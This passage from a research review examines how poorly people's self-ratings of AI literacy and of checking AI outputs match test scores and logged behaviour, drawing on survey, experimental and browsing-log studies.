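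Zhang and colleagues then analysed teachers who had learned about AI before and those who had not. Among the 186 who had, 75 mildly overrated themselves, 38 underrated themselves and 73 had ratings that matched their scores. Among the 102 who had not, 39 had high ratings and scores, 30 had low ratings and scores, and 33 had average ratings but slightly below-average scores.

In the discussion, the researchers say that earlier learning goes with "more balanced self-assessment" and that overestimation was milder among experienced teachers. Their results contradict this, because clear overestimation appeared only among the experienced teachers. Ratings and scores matched for 39 percent of experienced teachers and 68 percent of inexperienced ones. The results therefore don't support the claim that training improves self-assessment. They also don't show that training makes it worse, because the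 profiles came from separate analyses and the teachers weren't randomly assigned to training.

### The search for better agreement

None of these studies found a correlation above .25 between people's ratings of their AI literacy and their test scores. One small study, *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026), found a correlation of −.39 between six self-assessment questions and a five-question test (p ≈ .21). The correlation and p-value imply a group of only about 12 students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −.79 to .24. The paper suggests that students may be overestimating their abilities, but a correlation, even a negative one, doesn't show whether students rate themselves too high or too low.

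One group can also score higher on a test while another rates itself higher. When Hornberger and colleagues tested 1,465 students in three countries, the German students tended to know more, while the American students were more confident. The confidence scale included the statement "I have a good understanding of the basic principles of AI", which is close to what the test measured. Digital Scholarship's *AILIS 1.0* (2025) summarises a similar result from library science, obtained with a different instrument from Alon and Levkovich's AILIS. Library professionals outperformed students overall, but the students, especially those in their first year, reported higher self-efficacy. Both results compare group averages, so the most confident people within each group could still have been the best informed.

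### What a correlation of .05 means in practice

Suppose a manager asks 400 employees to rate their own AI literacy and assigns the 100 with the highest ratings to work that requires knowledge of AI. If the manager had picked 100 employees at random, about 25 of them would be in the top quarter on a knowledge test. The table shows how many of the 100 highest self-raters to expect in that top quarter at different correlations between self-ratings and test scores, assuming that the two have a joint normal distribution.

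| Correlation | Source of the figure | Of 100 top self-raters, number in the top quarter of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No relation | 25 |
| .05 | AICOS-S | 27 |
| .21 | MAILS and the Hornberger test | 34 |
| .24 | Highest value among the teachers | 35 |
| 1 | Perfect agreement | 100 |

If the correlation between self-ratings and test scores is .05, choosing 100 people by questionnaire yields two more well-informed people than drawing names at random. At .24 it yields ten more, which is a real improvement, but 65 of the 100 are still outside the top quarter.

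### Can measurement noise explain it?

Noise in either measure makes a correlation smaller. A careless click or a lucky guess adds to the spread of the scores but does nothing to make them move together. If researchers know how reliable each measure is, they can estimate what the correlation would be without the noise:

corrected r = r / √(rel₁ × rel₂)

Here rel₁ and rel₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. The teachers' highest correlation was .24, between self-ratings with a reliability of .77 and test scores with a reliability of .72. The square root of .77 × .72 is about .74, so the corrected value is .24 / .74, or about .32.

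The AICOS test has a reliability of .83 and the self-ratings .77, so correcting for unreliability raises their correlation only from .04 to .05. With self-ratings this reliable, a true correlation of .5 would appear as .04 only if the test's reliability were below .01, which would make its scores almost pure noise.

These corrections may be slightly too small because they use alpha, which does not account for day-to-day changes in a person's answers. If the reliability over time were only .65 for the teachers' self-ratings and .70 for the test, the corrected correlation would be about .36, which is still modest. The correction would not help the manager in the example either, because the available ratings still contain the noise.

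### How AI literacy compares with other abilities

In general, people are only moderately good at judging their abilities. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (2014), the psychologists Ethan Zell and Zlatan Krizan combined 22 meta-analyses covering areas such as academic ability, language, sport and medical skills. The correlation between self-evaluation and performance averaged .29 overall, and the average within each meta-analysis ranged from .09 to .63. In the manager's example, 38 of the 100 chosen people would be in the top quarter if the correlation were .29.

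The best results for AI literacy, .21 to .25, are therefore not far below the general average, but the AICOS results are below the bottom of the range. This is less surprising given that Zell and Krizan found that people judged themselves more accurately when they rated a specific ability instead of a broad one, and when the task was familiar, simple and objectively scored.

AI knowledge tests are objectively scored, but few of the other conditions that help self-ratings match test scores are present. The self-rating scales ask about a broad ability, using AI, and most respondents have never taken an AI test or had their knowledge marked. Someone who has used chatbots for years may never have learned whether their idea of how the system works is right, whereas a runner who has timed herself for years can rate her speed fairly well. Research on other abilities would therefore lead one to expect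 roughly this weak agreement, even if people are honest and not unusually vain about AI.

### Do the questionnaire and the test cover different things?

An accurate self-rating can fail to match a test score if the two measure different abilities. This could happen with the short MAILS. Only one of its ten items is about understanding AI, while four are about confidence, resisting AI's influence and managing emotions. Someone who truthfully reports staying calm when a chatbot fails gets a higher MAILS score but no extra marks on AICOS, which tests only knowledge.

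If self-ratings and test scores correlate weakly mainly because they cover different content, matching the content should raise the correlations. In the study with the full MAILS, scores on the knowledge test correlated at .25 with self-rated knowledge and at .17 with self-rated use of AI. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to be reliable in a sample of 120 people.

The teachers provide a better check. Four of their 12 correlations pair a self-rating with a test score on roughly the same content: concepts with conceptual understanding, evaluation with evaluating capabilities, and both use and ethics with practical and ethical use. These four average .14, while the other eight average .15. After correction for reliability, the averages are .19 and .20. Teachers' ratings of their own ethical awareness correlated more strongly with their scores on conceptual understanding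 (.23) than with their scores on practical and ethical use (.11).

Sharing a framework did not improve agreement, though the self-ratings and test questions were only loosely matched. One self-rating item about concepts was "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", and a teacher who can do that may still know nothing about temperature settings. A stricter study would ask people whether they could put the steps of supervised learning in order and then give them that task. Until someone does this for a whole test, the difference in content between self-ratings and tests remains part of the explanation, probably a larger part for the short MAILS than for the teachers' questionnaire.

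### Are the tests to blame?

AICOS scores are related to other things as a measure of knowledge should be, which makes it less likely that the correlation is weak because the self-ratings are right and the test is wrong. The scores correlated at .58 with 12 questions from two other AI tests and at .42 with a five-question quiz on computing and data. People who worked in or studied computer science scored nearly half a standard deviation higher than everyone else. Knowledge tests do still have faults, such as ambiguous questions and outdated answer keys.

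The .58 correlation partly reflects similarities between the tests. The other test questions deliberately overlapped with AICOS in content, and they were also multiple choice, so people who are good at eliminating wrong options would do well on both. Still, of 400 people, about 53 of the top 100 on one measure would also be in the top 100 on the other. The same AICOS scores barely correlated with self-ratings.

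A more convincing version of the objection is that the tests measure knowledge accurately, but people have something else in mind when they rate themselves. An office worker who rates her AI use 8 out of 10 may be thinking of the reports she finishes faster with a chatbot, a skill that multiple-choice questions barely measure. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge is only a limited part of AI literacy and that no objective test covered the other abilities. The weak correlations therefore show that self-ratings are a poor measure of knowledge, but not whether they reflect practical skill.

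### Confidence as a quality of its own

Self-ratings of AI literacy agree closely with each other. When Koch and colleagues gave 149 English-speaking adults several AI literacy questionnaires, the MAILS literacy score correlated at .85 with the total from another scale. Tests also agree with each other, but questionnaires agree only weakly with tests, even though both are supposed to measure AI literacy. Self-ratings must therefore reflect something consistent that the tests do not measure.

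Self-ratings most likely measure confidence, or what Markus and colleagues, quoting earlier consumer research, call the "feeling of knowing". The MAILS researchers partly accept this reading. Like the psychologist Albert Bandura, they treat people's answers as a measure of the strength of their "belief in their ability".

Other correlations fit this interpretation. Among the 120 working adults, self-rated literacy correlated at .49 with how often people used AI and at .42 with how often they learned about it, compared with .21 with test scores. Among the 149 English speakers, it correlated at .55 with a positive attitude towards AI. *AI advocates and cautious critics*, by Bewersdorff, Hornberger and colleagues, examines the sources of confidence among the same 1,465 students who had taken the Hornberger test. A summary from the Technical University of Munich, *How AI Literacy and Attitudes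 Shape University Student’s AI Self-efficacy*, lists positive attitudes, interest and hands-on experience as crucial to confidence, along with technical knowledge.

Some of this agreement probably arises because people also rated their own use of AI and their attitudes. Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring use from software logs. If self-ratings still followed logged use more closely than test scores, that would be much better evidence that experience makes people feel literate whether or not it teaches them how AI works.

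## Why do self-reports go wrong?

Some people misjudge their own AI literacy because they are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. Others know that they rarely check a chatbot's answers but don't want to admit it. An anonymous survey may help with the second problem, but it won't correct the self-rating of someone who wrongly believes that a chatbot looks up every answer in a database.

### Not knowing what one does not know

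People have to rate their own knowledge against what there is to know, so someone who has never heard of training data can't count it as a gap. In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued that people who are bad at something therefore also lack the skill to notice. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware* quotes them: "Their incompetence robs them of the ability to realize it".

Kruger and Dunning tested people on tasks such as logical reasoning and grammar, asked them how well they had done, and split them into quarters by score. According to *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness*, the low scorers greatly overestimated themselves and the high scorers, if anything, underestimated themselves. The two groups' average self-ratings hardly differed. Psychologists call this pattern the Dunning-Kruger effect.

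Part of the pattern appears even when self-ratings and scores are unrelated. Suppose 400 people guess what percentage of the group they beat, and their guesses are unrelated to their scores. People often think they are better than average, so let the guesses average 65% in each quarter of the group, ranked by score.

| Quarter by test score | Average true percentile | Average guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
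| Lowest | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 |
| Second lowest | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 |
| Second highest | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 |
| Highest | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 |

Nobody in this group has any idea where they rank. The low scorers look very overconfident and the high scorers look modest because their true percentiles differ. Self-ratings of AI literacy are so weakly related to scores on knowledge tests that a study that sorted people by test score would probably produce a similar table.

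Luck adds to the Dunning–Kruger effect. Some people land in the lowest quarter because they guessed badly that day, and they would do better on a second test. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The limits of the scale also contribute, since a person who got every question wrong can overestimate their score but not underestimate it. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) base their explanation on such limits in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*.

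*Skill and self-knowledge* measured skill on one block of trials and self-assessment errors on another to control for luck in the test. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, with skill correlating at −.43 with errors about the score and at −.57 with errors about rank. But the performance scores accounted for nearly all of this pattern, and differences in self-insight contributed almost nothing or worked slightly against it. For creativity, a separate study found no strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect (*No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*).

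Evidence also supports Kruger and Dunning's account. They found that training people in the skill greatly reduced the effect, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out, a result that the arithmetic in the table doesn't predict. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* also counts two of the original studies and some later work as evidence against a purely statistical explanation. Low scorers often do overrate themselves, but it is still disputed whether their lack of skill makes them worse judges than everyone else.

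A common mistake that can create the pattern is to subtract each person's test score from their self-rating and then correlate the difference with the test score, which uses the test score twice. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) analyses a survey in which Canadian adults took a skills assessment and then judged how they had done, and rejects the difference score for this reason. A more direct test for a double burden is to ask people how sure they are of each answer and check whether low scorers are worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

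### Overestimation with and without ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of judgement in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, later published in a journal as "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser". Participants in the United States solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test. Those in the AI groups had ChatGPT beside the problems and had to prompt it at least once per problem. Afterwards, all participants estimated how many problems they had solved.

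| Group | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

In Study 1 nobody solved more than 16 problems, so the average estimate was higher than the best score. In Study 2 the researchers promised extra money for an accurate estimate, but people still overestimated by nearly four points. The bonus was only 50 pence, but the result suggests people were not simply too lazy to think about how they had done.

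In Study 2, ChatGPT raised people's scores by about 3.6 points and their estimates of those scores by about 3.5, so they overestimated themselves about as much as people who worked without it. Study 1, which used an older sample as its comparison, had suggested that AI users overestimate themselves more than other people. Study 2 had its own comparison group and did not confirm this.

Some AI users may have overestimated their scores because they misjudged ChatGPT, not their own ability. In Study 1, they thought it would have solved between 17 and 18 of the problems on its own, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. Anyone who copied its answers and trusted them would overestimate their own score by about four points. People who worked without AI must have overestimated their scores for other reasons.

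The best-known finding from these studies is that people with higher AI literacy judged themselves less accurately. Fernandes and colleagues measured literacy with SNAIL, a self-rating scale, so the finding is about people who rate their own understanding of AI highly.

| Correlation of self-rated technical understanding with | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated score | .17 | .18 |
| Actual score | −.06 | −.04 |
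| Overestimation | .21 | .20 |

People who described themselves as technically knowledgeable also thought they had solved more problems correctly, but they had not. General self-confidence would produce this pattern. The correlations are small, and the other two parts of SNAIL correlated even more weakly with overestimation, at .14 or less. Participants also filled in SNAIL after the problems, so those who thought they had done well may have rated their AI skills higher as a result.

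The studies therefore don't show that learning about AI makes people worse judges of themselves, and Fernandes and colleagues list the self-reported literacy measure as a limitation. They also didn't collect SNAIL scores from the group without AI, so it is unclear whether the same people would have overestimated themselves without ChatGPT. To answer the question, researchers would have to repeat the study with a knowledge test such as Hornberger's.

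Participants had some sense of which answers were right. In Study 1, their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for correct answers and 77 for wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person would have been more confident in the right one about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Low scorers were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as high scorers were. The correlation between this ability and the score was .03 in Study 1 and .09 in Study 2. This counts against the idea of a double burden, in which people who score poorly are also worse at recognizing their mistakes, at least when ChatGPT supplies many of the answers.

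People sometimes underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-item final test and, on average, scored between half an item and one item higher than they had predicted. The differences between those who had practised with AI and those who had not could be due to chance. Researchers can't correct for overconfidence with a fixed discount, because both the size and the direction of the error depend on the task.

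### Claiming to know invented terms

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus developed a method that catches unjustified claims without a full knowledge test. Respondents mark which terms on a list they know, and some of the terms do not exist. Claiming a real term is a hit, and claiming an invented one is a false alarm. The score comes from signal detection theory, which engineers first used to measure how well radar operators told aircraft from noise:

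d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Someone who claims to know invented terms as often as real ones has a d′ of 0.

| | Real terms claimed | Invented terms claimed | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 40% | 0.84 | −0.25 | about 1.1 |
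| Ben | 60% | 5% | 0.25 | −1.64 | about 1.9 |

An ordinary familiarity question would rank Anna above Ben because she says she is familiar with more of the real terms. But she also says she is familiar with two in five of the invented ones, so her answers are weaker evidence of knowledge, and Ben's d′ is much higher.

People who feel most expert are especially likely to claim knowledge of things that don't exist. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge* describes experiments in which people who thought they knew a lot about biology were more likely to claim familiarity with the made-up terms "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual", even after a warning that some of the terms were fake. To confirm that feeling expert leads people to overclaim, the researchers also gave some participants that feeling with an easy geography quiz.

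People who claim to recognize a made-up term are not always boasting. "Meta-toxins" is made of familiar parts, so a reader may work out a plausible meaning and mistake it for a memory. This also happens with real terms. A person who marks "supervised learning" as familiar may only be thinking of a teacher in a classroom.

AMCA, the AILS, SNAIL and MAILS include no invented terms, and published uses of the method with AI vocabulary are hard to find. Decoys such as printed magazines served a similar purpose in the first version of Dogruel's test, but the team later removed them. An AI version could mix real terms such as "training data" and "supervised learning" with invented phrases such as "neural ballast". Its designers would have to keep checking that the invented phrases had not come into use, because AI researchers often coin new terms. They would also need many such phrases, because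 with only five, one careless tick raises a person's false-alarm rate from 0 to 20 percent.

### Giving the respectable answer

Social desirability bias is the gap between what is true of a person and what they report when they expect others to judge the answer by some norm. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three motives: fear of material consequences, such as losing a job; worry about what others will think; and the desire to protect one's self-image, which can distort answers even in a fully anonymous survey. An accountant who thinks of herself as careful may agree that she often checks AI content because she finds it unpleasant to admit, even privately, that she doesn't.

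The surest way to detect the bias is to compare each person's answer with a record of what they did. Bursztyn and colleagues review a study of businesses in Uganda in which 85 percent of those that evaded taxes denied it. Few people falsely confess to something disreputable. For respectable behaviour such as voting, the usual error is a false claim, and many people who did not vote say they did. Checking AI outputs is respectable, so most false answers probably come from people who don't check.

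Another method is to ask people about themselves and their peers. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), Ling, Kale and Imas surveyed 338 university students. About 60 percent said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. When the team asked undergraduates to explain the gap, many mentioned shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to the University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use*.

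This explanation is plausible but unproven. As the broadcaster KQED notes, students may be hiding their own use, overestimating their peers' use, or both. But participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) underestimated how many people use chatbots to write messages, and thought their friends and relatives were less likely to do so than the general population. People's estimates of their peers' use are therefore an uncertain benchmark.

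The answer that looks good also depends on who is asking. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed that employees might exaggerate their AI use if their employer wants them to use it. A questionnaire that counts frequent use as literacy could underrate students who hide their use and overrate employees who exaggerate theirs. Both groups would have reason to exaggerate how carefully they check AI outputs.

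A much easier approach is to measure how strongly each person tends to give respectable answers in general. Lau and colleagues gave 290 AI users the 13-item short form of the Marlowe-Crowne scale, which includes statements that are admirable but rarely true, such as "I have never intensely disliked anyone". People who mark many of them as true are probably trying to look good. If trying to look good also inflated their answers about critical thinking in AI use, the two scores should correlate. The correlation was .01, and with 290 people a true value much above .1 is unlikely.

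This is good evidence against one explanation, that high scorers on the AI scale are simply people who want to seem saintly. It doesn't show that the answers are accurate, for several reasons:

- The Marlowe-Crowne items are about manners and character. A person who happily admits to disliking a colleague may still care a great deal about seeming competent with technology.
- If everybody exaggerates their checking by about the same amount, the exaggeration can't correlate with anything.
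- The respondents were paid volunteers on a survey website, with no reason to fear for their jobs. The same items in a compulsory survey by an employer could produce very different answers.

### Different yardsticks

An item such as "I can skilfully use AI applications" doesn't specify whom respondents should compare themselves with. A programmer may think of the best engineer on her team and mark 4, while a retired teacher thinks of friends who have never opened a chatbot and marks 6. Psychologists call this the reference-group effect. It could help explain why first-year students rated themselves above library professionals who knew more, and why American students were more confident than better-informed German ones. A course on AI can also raise the standard people judge themselves by, so that they learn a lot but rate themselves no higher.

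People can be poor at judging how they compare with others. In Fernandes and colleagues' Study 1, participants believed on average that they had done better than 69 percent of the others, although the true average can't be far from 50. The lowest-scoring group put themselves at 65 percent and the highest-scoring group at 71, even though the groups' average scores were five points apart. Participants could not see how anyone else had done.

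Researchers can detect whether people rate themselves by different standards by having everyone rate the same imaginary person, described in an anchoring vignette. Suppose a programmer rates her own AI literacy at 4 and a retired teacher chooses 6. Both then rate Maria, who uses a chatbot to rewrite her emails but can't say where its answers come from. If the programmer gives Maria a 2 and the teacher gives her a 5, the programmer has placed herself two points above Maria, and the teacher only one. The method assumes that people judge Maria by the standard they apply to themselves, which vain or modest people may not do.

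### Agreeing with any statement

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a habit called acquiescence. On all 13 items of Lau and colleagues' scale, agreement counts as critical thinking, so a person who strongly agrees with everything gets the maximum score of 5. Reverse-scored items reduce this inflation. Three of the 12 AILS items are reversed, so someone who marks 7 throughout gets 66 of the 84 points, an average of 5.5 per item. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) used six AILS items, two of them reversed, so the same respondent would average 5. On a scale with equal numbers of both kinds, they would average 4, the midpoint.

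Reversed items also help researchers find these respondents. Two of the six items are "I can use AI applications or products to improve my work efficiency" and "I do not know how AI technology can help me". Anyone who strongly agrees with both contradicts themselves, but they may have missed the word "not", as some people perhaps missed "never" in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. A reversed item without a negative, such as "I usually use an AI answer as it stands", would help separate habitual agreement from careless reading.

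Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say, can also make unrelated questionnaires seem related. It probably had little influence on the .70 correlation between Lau and colleagues' scale and a general questionnaire on critical thinking. People who agree with everything would also agree with statements about being dependent on AI, such as feeling an urge to use it when it may not be necessary, yet the scale's correlation with AI dependence among the same 376 adults was −.01. In the later sample of 290 AI users, the scale's correlation with AI dependence was .19, so acquiescence could have had more influence there.

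### Vague words and forgotten acts

Words such as "often" and "sometimes" are vague unless the questionnaire defines them. Lau and colleagues defined them when asking how often people used AI ("often" meant almost every day, and "sometimes" meant a few times a week), but not in their items on checking. To see how much the wording matters, researchers could also ask respondents how many times they checked, then compare the counts among people who gave the same rating.

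Asking people for a count helps only if they can remember what they did. Routine acts are hard to remember individually. Few people, for example, could say how many times they looked at their phone yesterday. When asked about a habit, people probably answer from a general idea of what they are like.

*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared people's self-reports with their chat histories. Fifty-two people reported how they used AI for personal questions, then donated their histories, about 140,000 prompts in all. The researchers distinguished eight roles that people give the AI, such as making a decision for them or helping them weigh one up, and used a language model to label the prompts. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role they gave the AI most often. Random guessing would have produced about six or seven correct answers.

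People's reports made their use of AI look more thoughtful than their histories did. Asking the AI to make a decision ranked first in the histories but third in the reports. Asking it to help them think through a judgement ranked second to last in the histories but second in the reports. Forgetting alone should not favour the more thoughtful role, so people seem to have filled the gaps with a flattering picture of themselves, although some may have understood the roles differently from how the language model applied them when labelling the prompts. After seeing the analysis, 92 percent agreed that it reflected their use accurately, and many were surprised, including one who had not expected to see the AI telling them what to think or do "66% of the time".

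People can misjudge their habits even when they don't have to rely on memory. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compares how people said they would do simple tasks with how they did them. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54 percent did. Likewise, 21 percent used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. The study covers using AI, not checking its outputs, but people may misjudge checking too, since it is just as routine and at least as flattering to report.

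### Shifted averages and scrambled rankings

A self-rating can be thought of as a sum:

rating = true level + shared shift + personal error

If all respondents overrate or underrate themselves by the same amount, the average is wrong but the ranking and all the correlations stay the same, and researchers who know the size of the error can subtract it. Errors that differ from one respondent to the next can put the wrong people at the top of the ranking.

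| Cause | Effect on the average | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what one is missing | Often too high, sometimes too low | Intact if everyone misses equally much, otherwise scrambled |
| Overclaiming | Too high | Scrambled, because people differ in how readily they claim |
| Social desirability | Too high for checking; either way for AI use | Intact if everyone exaggerates equally, otherwise scrambled |
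| Different yardsticks | Either way | Scrambled, especially between groups |
| Acquiescence | Too high if agreement always counts as literacy | Scrambled, because only some people do it |
| Vague frequency words | No fixed direction | Scrambled |
| Faulty memory | Towards the preferred self-image | Scrambled |

Social desirability can lead people to claim that they check AI outputs when they don't. Suppose that 30 of 100 employees check and say so, and that 28 of the other 70 falsely say they do. The survey result would be 58 percent instead of 30. A manager who knew the true rate could correct the total, but still couldn't tell which of the 58 employees actually check.

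Shared shifts can't explain why self-ratings correlate so weakly with tests, so the personal errors must be large or related to knowledge. If they are unrelated to knowledge, the correlation between ratings and true levels is

r = 1 / √(1 + s²)

where s is the spread of the personal errors divided by the spread of the true levels. Errors that vary as much as knowledge does (s = 1) still leave a correlation of .71, and errors that vary twice as much leave .45. To bring it down to .05, the errors would have to vary 20 times as much as knowledge, and the ratings would then be measuring almost nothing but the errors.

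Even small errors can make self-reports misleading if the errors depend on what people know. Suppose everyone judges themselves against the people around them, and well-informed people mostly know other well-informed people. A data scientist who could answer nine of ten test questions and an office worker who could answer three might then both rate themselves 5, because each correctly judges that they know slightly more than their colleagues.

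## Do people who say they check AI outputs actually check them?

No published study appears to have surveyed people about checking AI outputs and then logged whether those same people did it. Four kinds of evidence come close, listed here from the least direct measure of behaviour to the most direct.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | "I would verify this answer" | Costs nothing to say |
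| Recalled habit | "I often click the links" | Depends on memory and on what "often" means |
| Report after a task | "I verified most of the statements" | People remember better but may still flatter themselves |
| Logged action | A visit to a source page before answering | Leaves out checks in the head or on another device |

### Respected names and the intention to check

Knor, Reiss and colleagues, in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, studied whether 1,417 people in Germany intended to verify AI search answers to political questions about the 2024 European elections. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features at random to see which ones change people's choices. The features were the answer's topic, whether it was true, which sources it cited and whether a disclaimer told the user to verify it.

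Neither the disclaimers nor the cited sources made participants measurably more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. Participants were more likely to verify answers they doubted, but a fluent wrong answer may not raise doubt. No participant had to do a real, time-consuming check, so the experiment is better evidence of what makes people want to verify than of how often they do it.

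Interviews suggest why citing a respected source might discourage people from checking an AI answer. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, describes a study of 20 people who use AI for news. Participants scanned the citations for names such as CNN or the New York Times, often without clicking. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said participants called this "a transitive property", meaning that they trust CNN, so they trust an AI answer that cites CNN. That reasoning fails when the chatbot misattributes a quote or fabricates a link, and the Tow Center for Digital Journalism has caught chatbots doing both.

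Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this habit is, but a larger experiment is consistent with them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports that reference links raised Americans' trust in AI search answers even when the links were wrong or invented. People who only glance at the names of an AI's sources could still truthfully say that they look at them.

### A third of people, one visit in a hundred

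The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries, including the United States, in June and July 2025. When asked to recall their habits, 33 percent of those who had seen AI-generated search answers said they always or often clicked the links in them, 37 percent said sometimes, and 28 percent said rarely or never.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records instead. Pew analyzed the March 2025 Google searches of 900 US adults who had agreed to install an app that tracked their browsing. They clicked a source cited in the AI summary in 1 percent of their visits to pages that had a summary.

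The Reuters Institute counted people and Pew counted visits, but their figures are still hard to reconcile. If everyone made the same number of visits, and the only people who ever clicked were the 33 percent who said they did so always or often, an overall rate of 1 percent would mean that those people clicked in about 3 percent of their visits. If "often" meant even one visit in five, the overall rate would be 6.6 percent.

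Some of the gap may come from the methods. The surveys covered different countries and months, and people who search a lot may click least. Pew also reran the March searches in April and assumed that any summary that appeared then had also appeared in March. It matched clicks against only the first three links in each summary. But even if half of the visits had no summary and all the clicks came from the other half, the click rate would only double to 2 percent.

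Pew's 1 percent also leaves out other ways people may have checked. Users clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits with a summary, and some may have been comparing the summary with another page. Others may have run a second search to check it. People clicked ordinary results more often when there was no summary (15 percent of visits), but the summary may not fully explain the difference. Google showed summaries for 53 percent of searches of ten words or more and only 8 percent of one- or two-word searches, so visits with and without summaries involved different kinds of searches.

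People may also click through to a source for reasons other than checking. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 51 percent of the chatbot users who clicked through to news sources said they did so to get more detail. They were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify the news, but this is again self-reported, and the report warns that poor recall and the wish to look good may distort such answers.

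Pew's analysis doesn't measure AI literacy or self-reported checking, so it can't show whether the people who say they check AI outputs are the ones who click links.

### Twelve statements and a questionnaire

Lau and colleagues came closer to testing their own scale in the last of their six studies. They recruited 200 adults online, kept 191, and had them judge 12 statements in a chatbot built into the survey. Half of the statements were true and half were false. Six came with a working link to a page with relevant information. For the other six, the link led to an irrelevant page, failed to load or couldn't be clicked. The researchers randomly paired links with statements for each participant, so the same statement was easy to check for some people and hard for others.

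Participants marked each statement correct, incorrect or unsure. They then reported how many they had verified, on a scale from none (0) to all (4), and which methods they had used. After a short writing task, they filled in the 13-item Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale.

| Outcome | Change with each extra point on the scale | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Reported amount of checking, 0 to 4 | +0.28 | 2% |
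| Number of methods reported, 0 to 4 | +0.15 | 3% |
| Statements judged correctly | +6.9 percentage points | 6% |

The first row is the study's closest evidence on checking, and it is weak. The 0.28 has a 95 percent interval from just above 0 to 0.56 and corresponds to a correlation of about .15. Both measures were self-reports from one sitting, which could inflate the correlation. The order of the questions could also inflate it, because someone who had just reported verifying most of the statements might feel bound to agree a few minutes later that they often check AI content. Even so, the scale explained only 2 percent of the variation in the checking people said they had just done.

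The relation between people's scores and how much they check may be stronger than this task showed. The researchers had told participants that they didn't need other AI tools or search engines, so habitual checkers who took them at their word would have checked less than usual. One paid session of about 17 minutes is also a small sample of anyone's habits. And verification counts for only a third of the total score.

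The accuracy result is stronger, with about 0.8 more statements out of 12 judged correctly for each point on the scale, but people can be accurate without checking. Ten participants said they had relied on sources such as their own memory. Lau and colleagues sensibly didn't count this as verification, but a person who already knows that a statement is false still gets credit for judging it correctly.

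Willingness to guess could also raise accuracy, because "unsure" never earned a point. Each guess in place of "unsure" adds half a correct answer on average, or 4.2 percentage points, so fewer than two extra guesses would produce the whole 6.9-point difference. If people who rate themselves as critical thinkers are also more willing to guess, the scale would predict accuracy even if they never opened a link.

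For statements without usable evidence on the page, accuracy was 10.3 points higher for each extra point on the scale. For statements with a relevant link, it was 3.5 points higher, which could be chance. Lau and colleagues conclude that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere. They may have, but the team asked about searches instead of recording them. Knowledge or guessing would produce the same pattern, so these results don't settle whether high scorers actually checked.

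Taken alone, the five verification items predicted accuracy better when there was a relevant link to open. Each extra point on these items was associated with 4.7 points higher accuracy, though they explained only about 3 percent of the variation. This is the study's best sign that people who report checking make more use of sources, but it would be much more convincing if the study had counted clicks on the links.

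### A browser log with 199 people

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to log the addresses of the pages people visited while answering questions. The 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. Each question appeared with a chatbot's answer, which the researchers made right for about half of each person's questions and wrong for the rest. Participants could use any other source.

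Eighty-two people checked all six questions on websites other than AI tools, 63 checked none and only 54 checked some. If visits to other chatbots and AI summaries also count, 28 percent of participants never consulted another source. Between 36 and 38 percent didn't consult one on any given question, so people did so for a little over 60 percent of the answers.

Checking varied mostly between people and hardly at all between questions. Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on whether participants looked elsewhere, so those who checked were not singling out its wrong answers.

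Yazan and colleagues measured "chatbot literacy" by asking people how familiar they were with seven items related to AI and chatbots, from "none" to "fully". This self-rating, much like the ones in awareness surveys, did not predict whether people visited ordinary websites, visited other AI tools or sent the chatbot a message.

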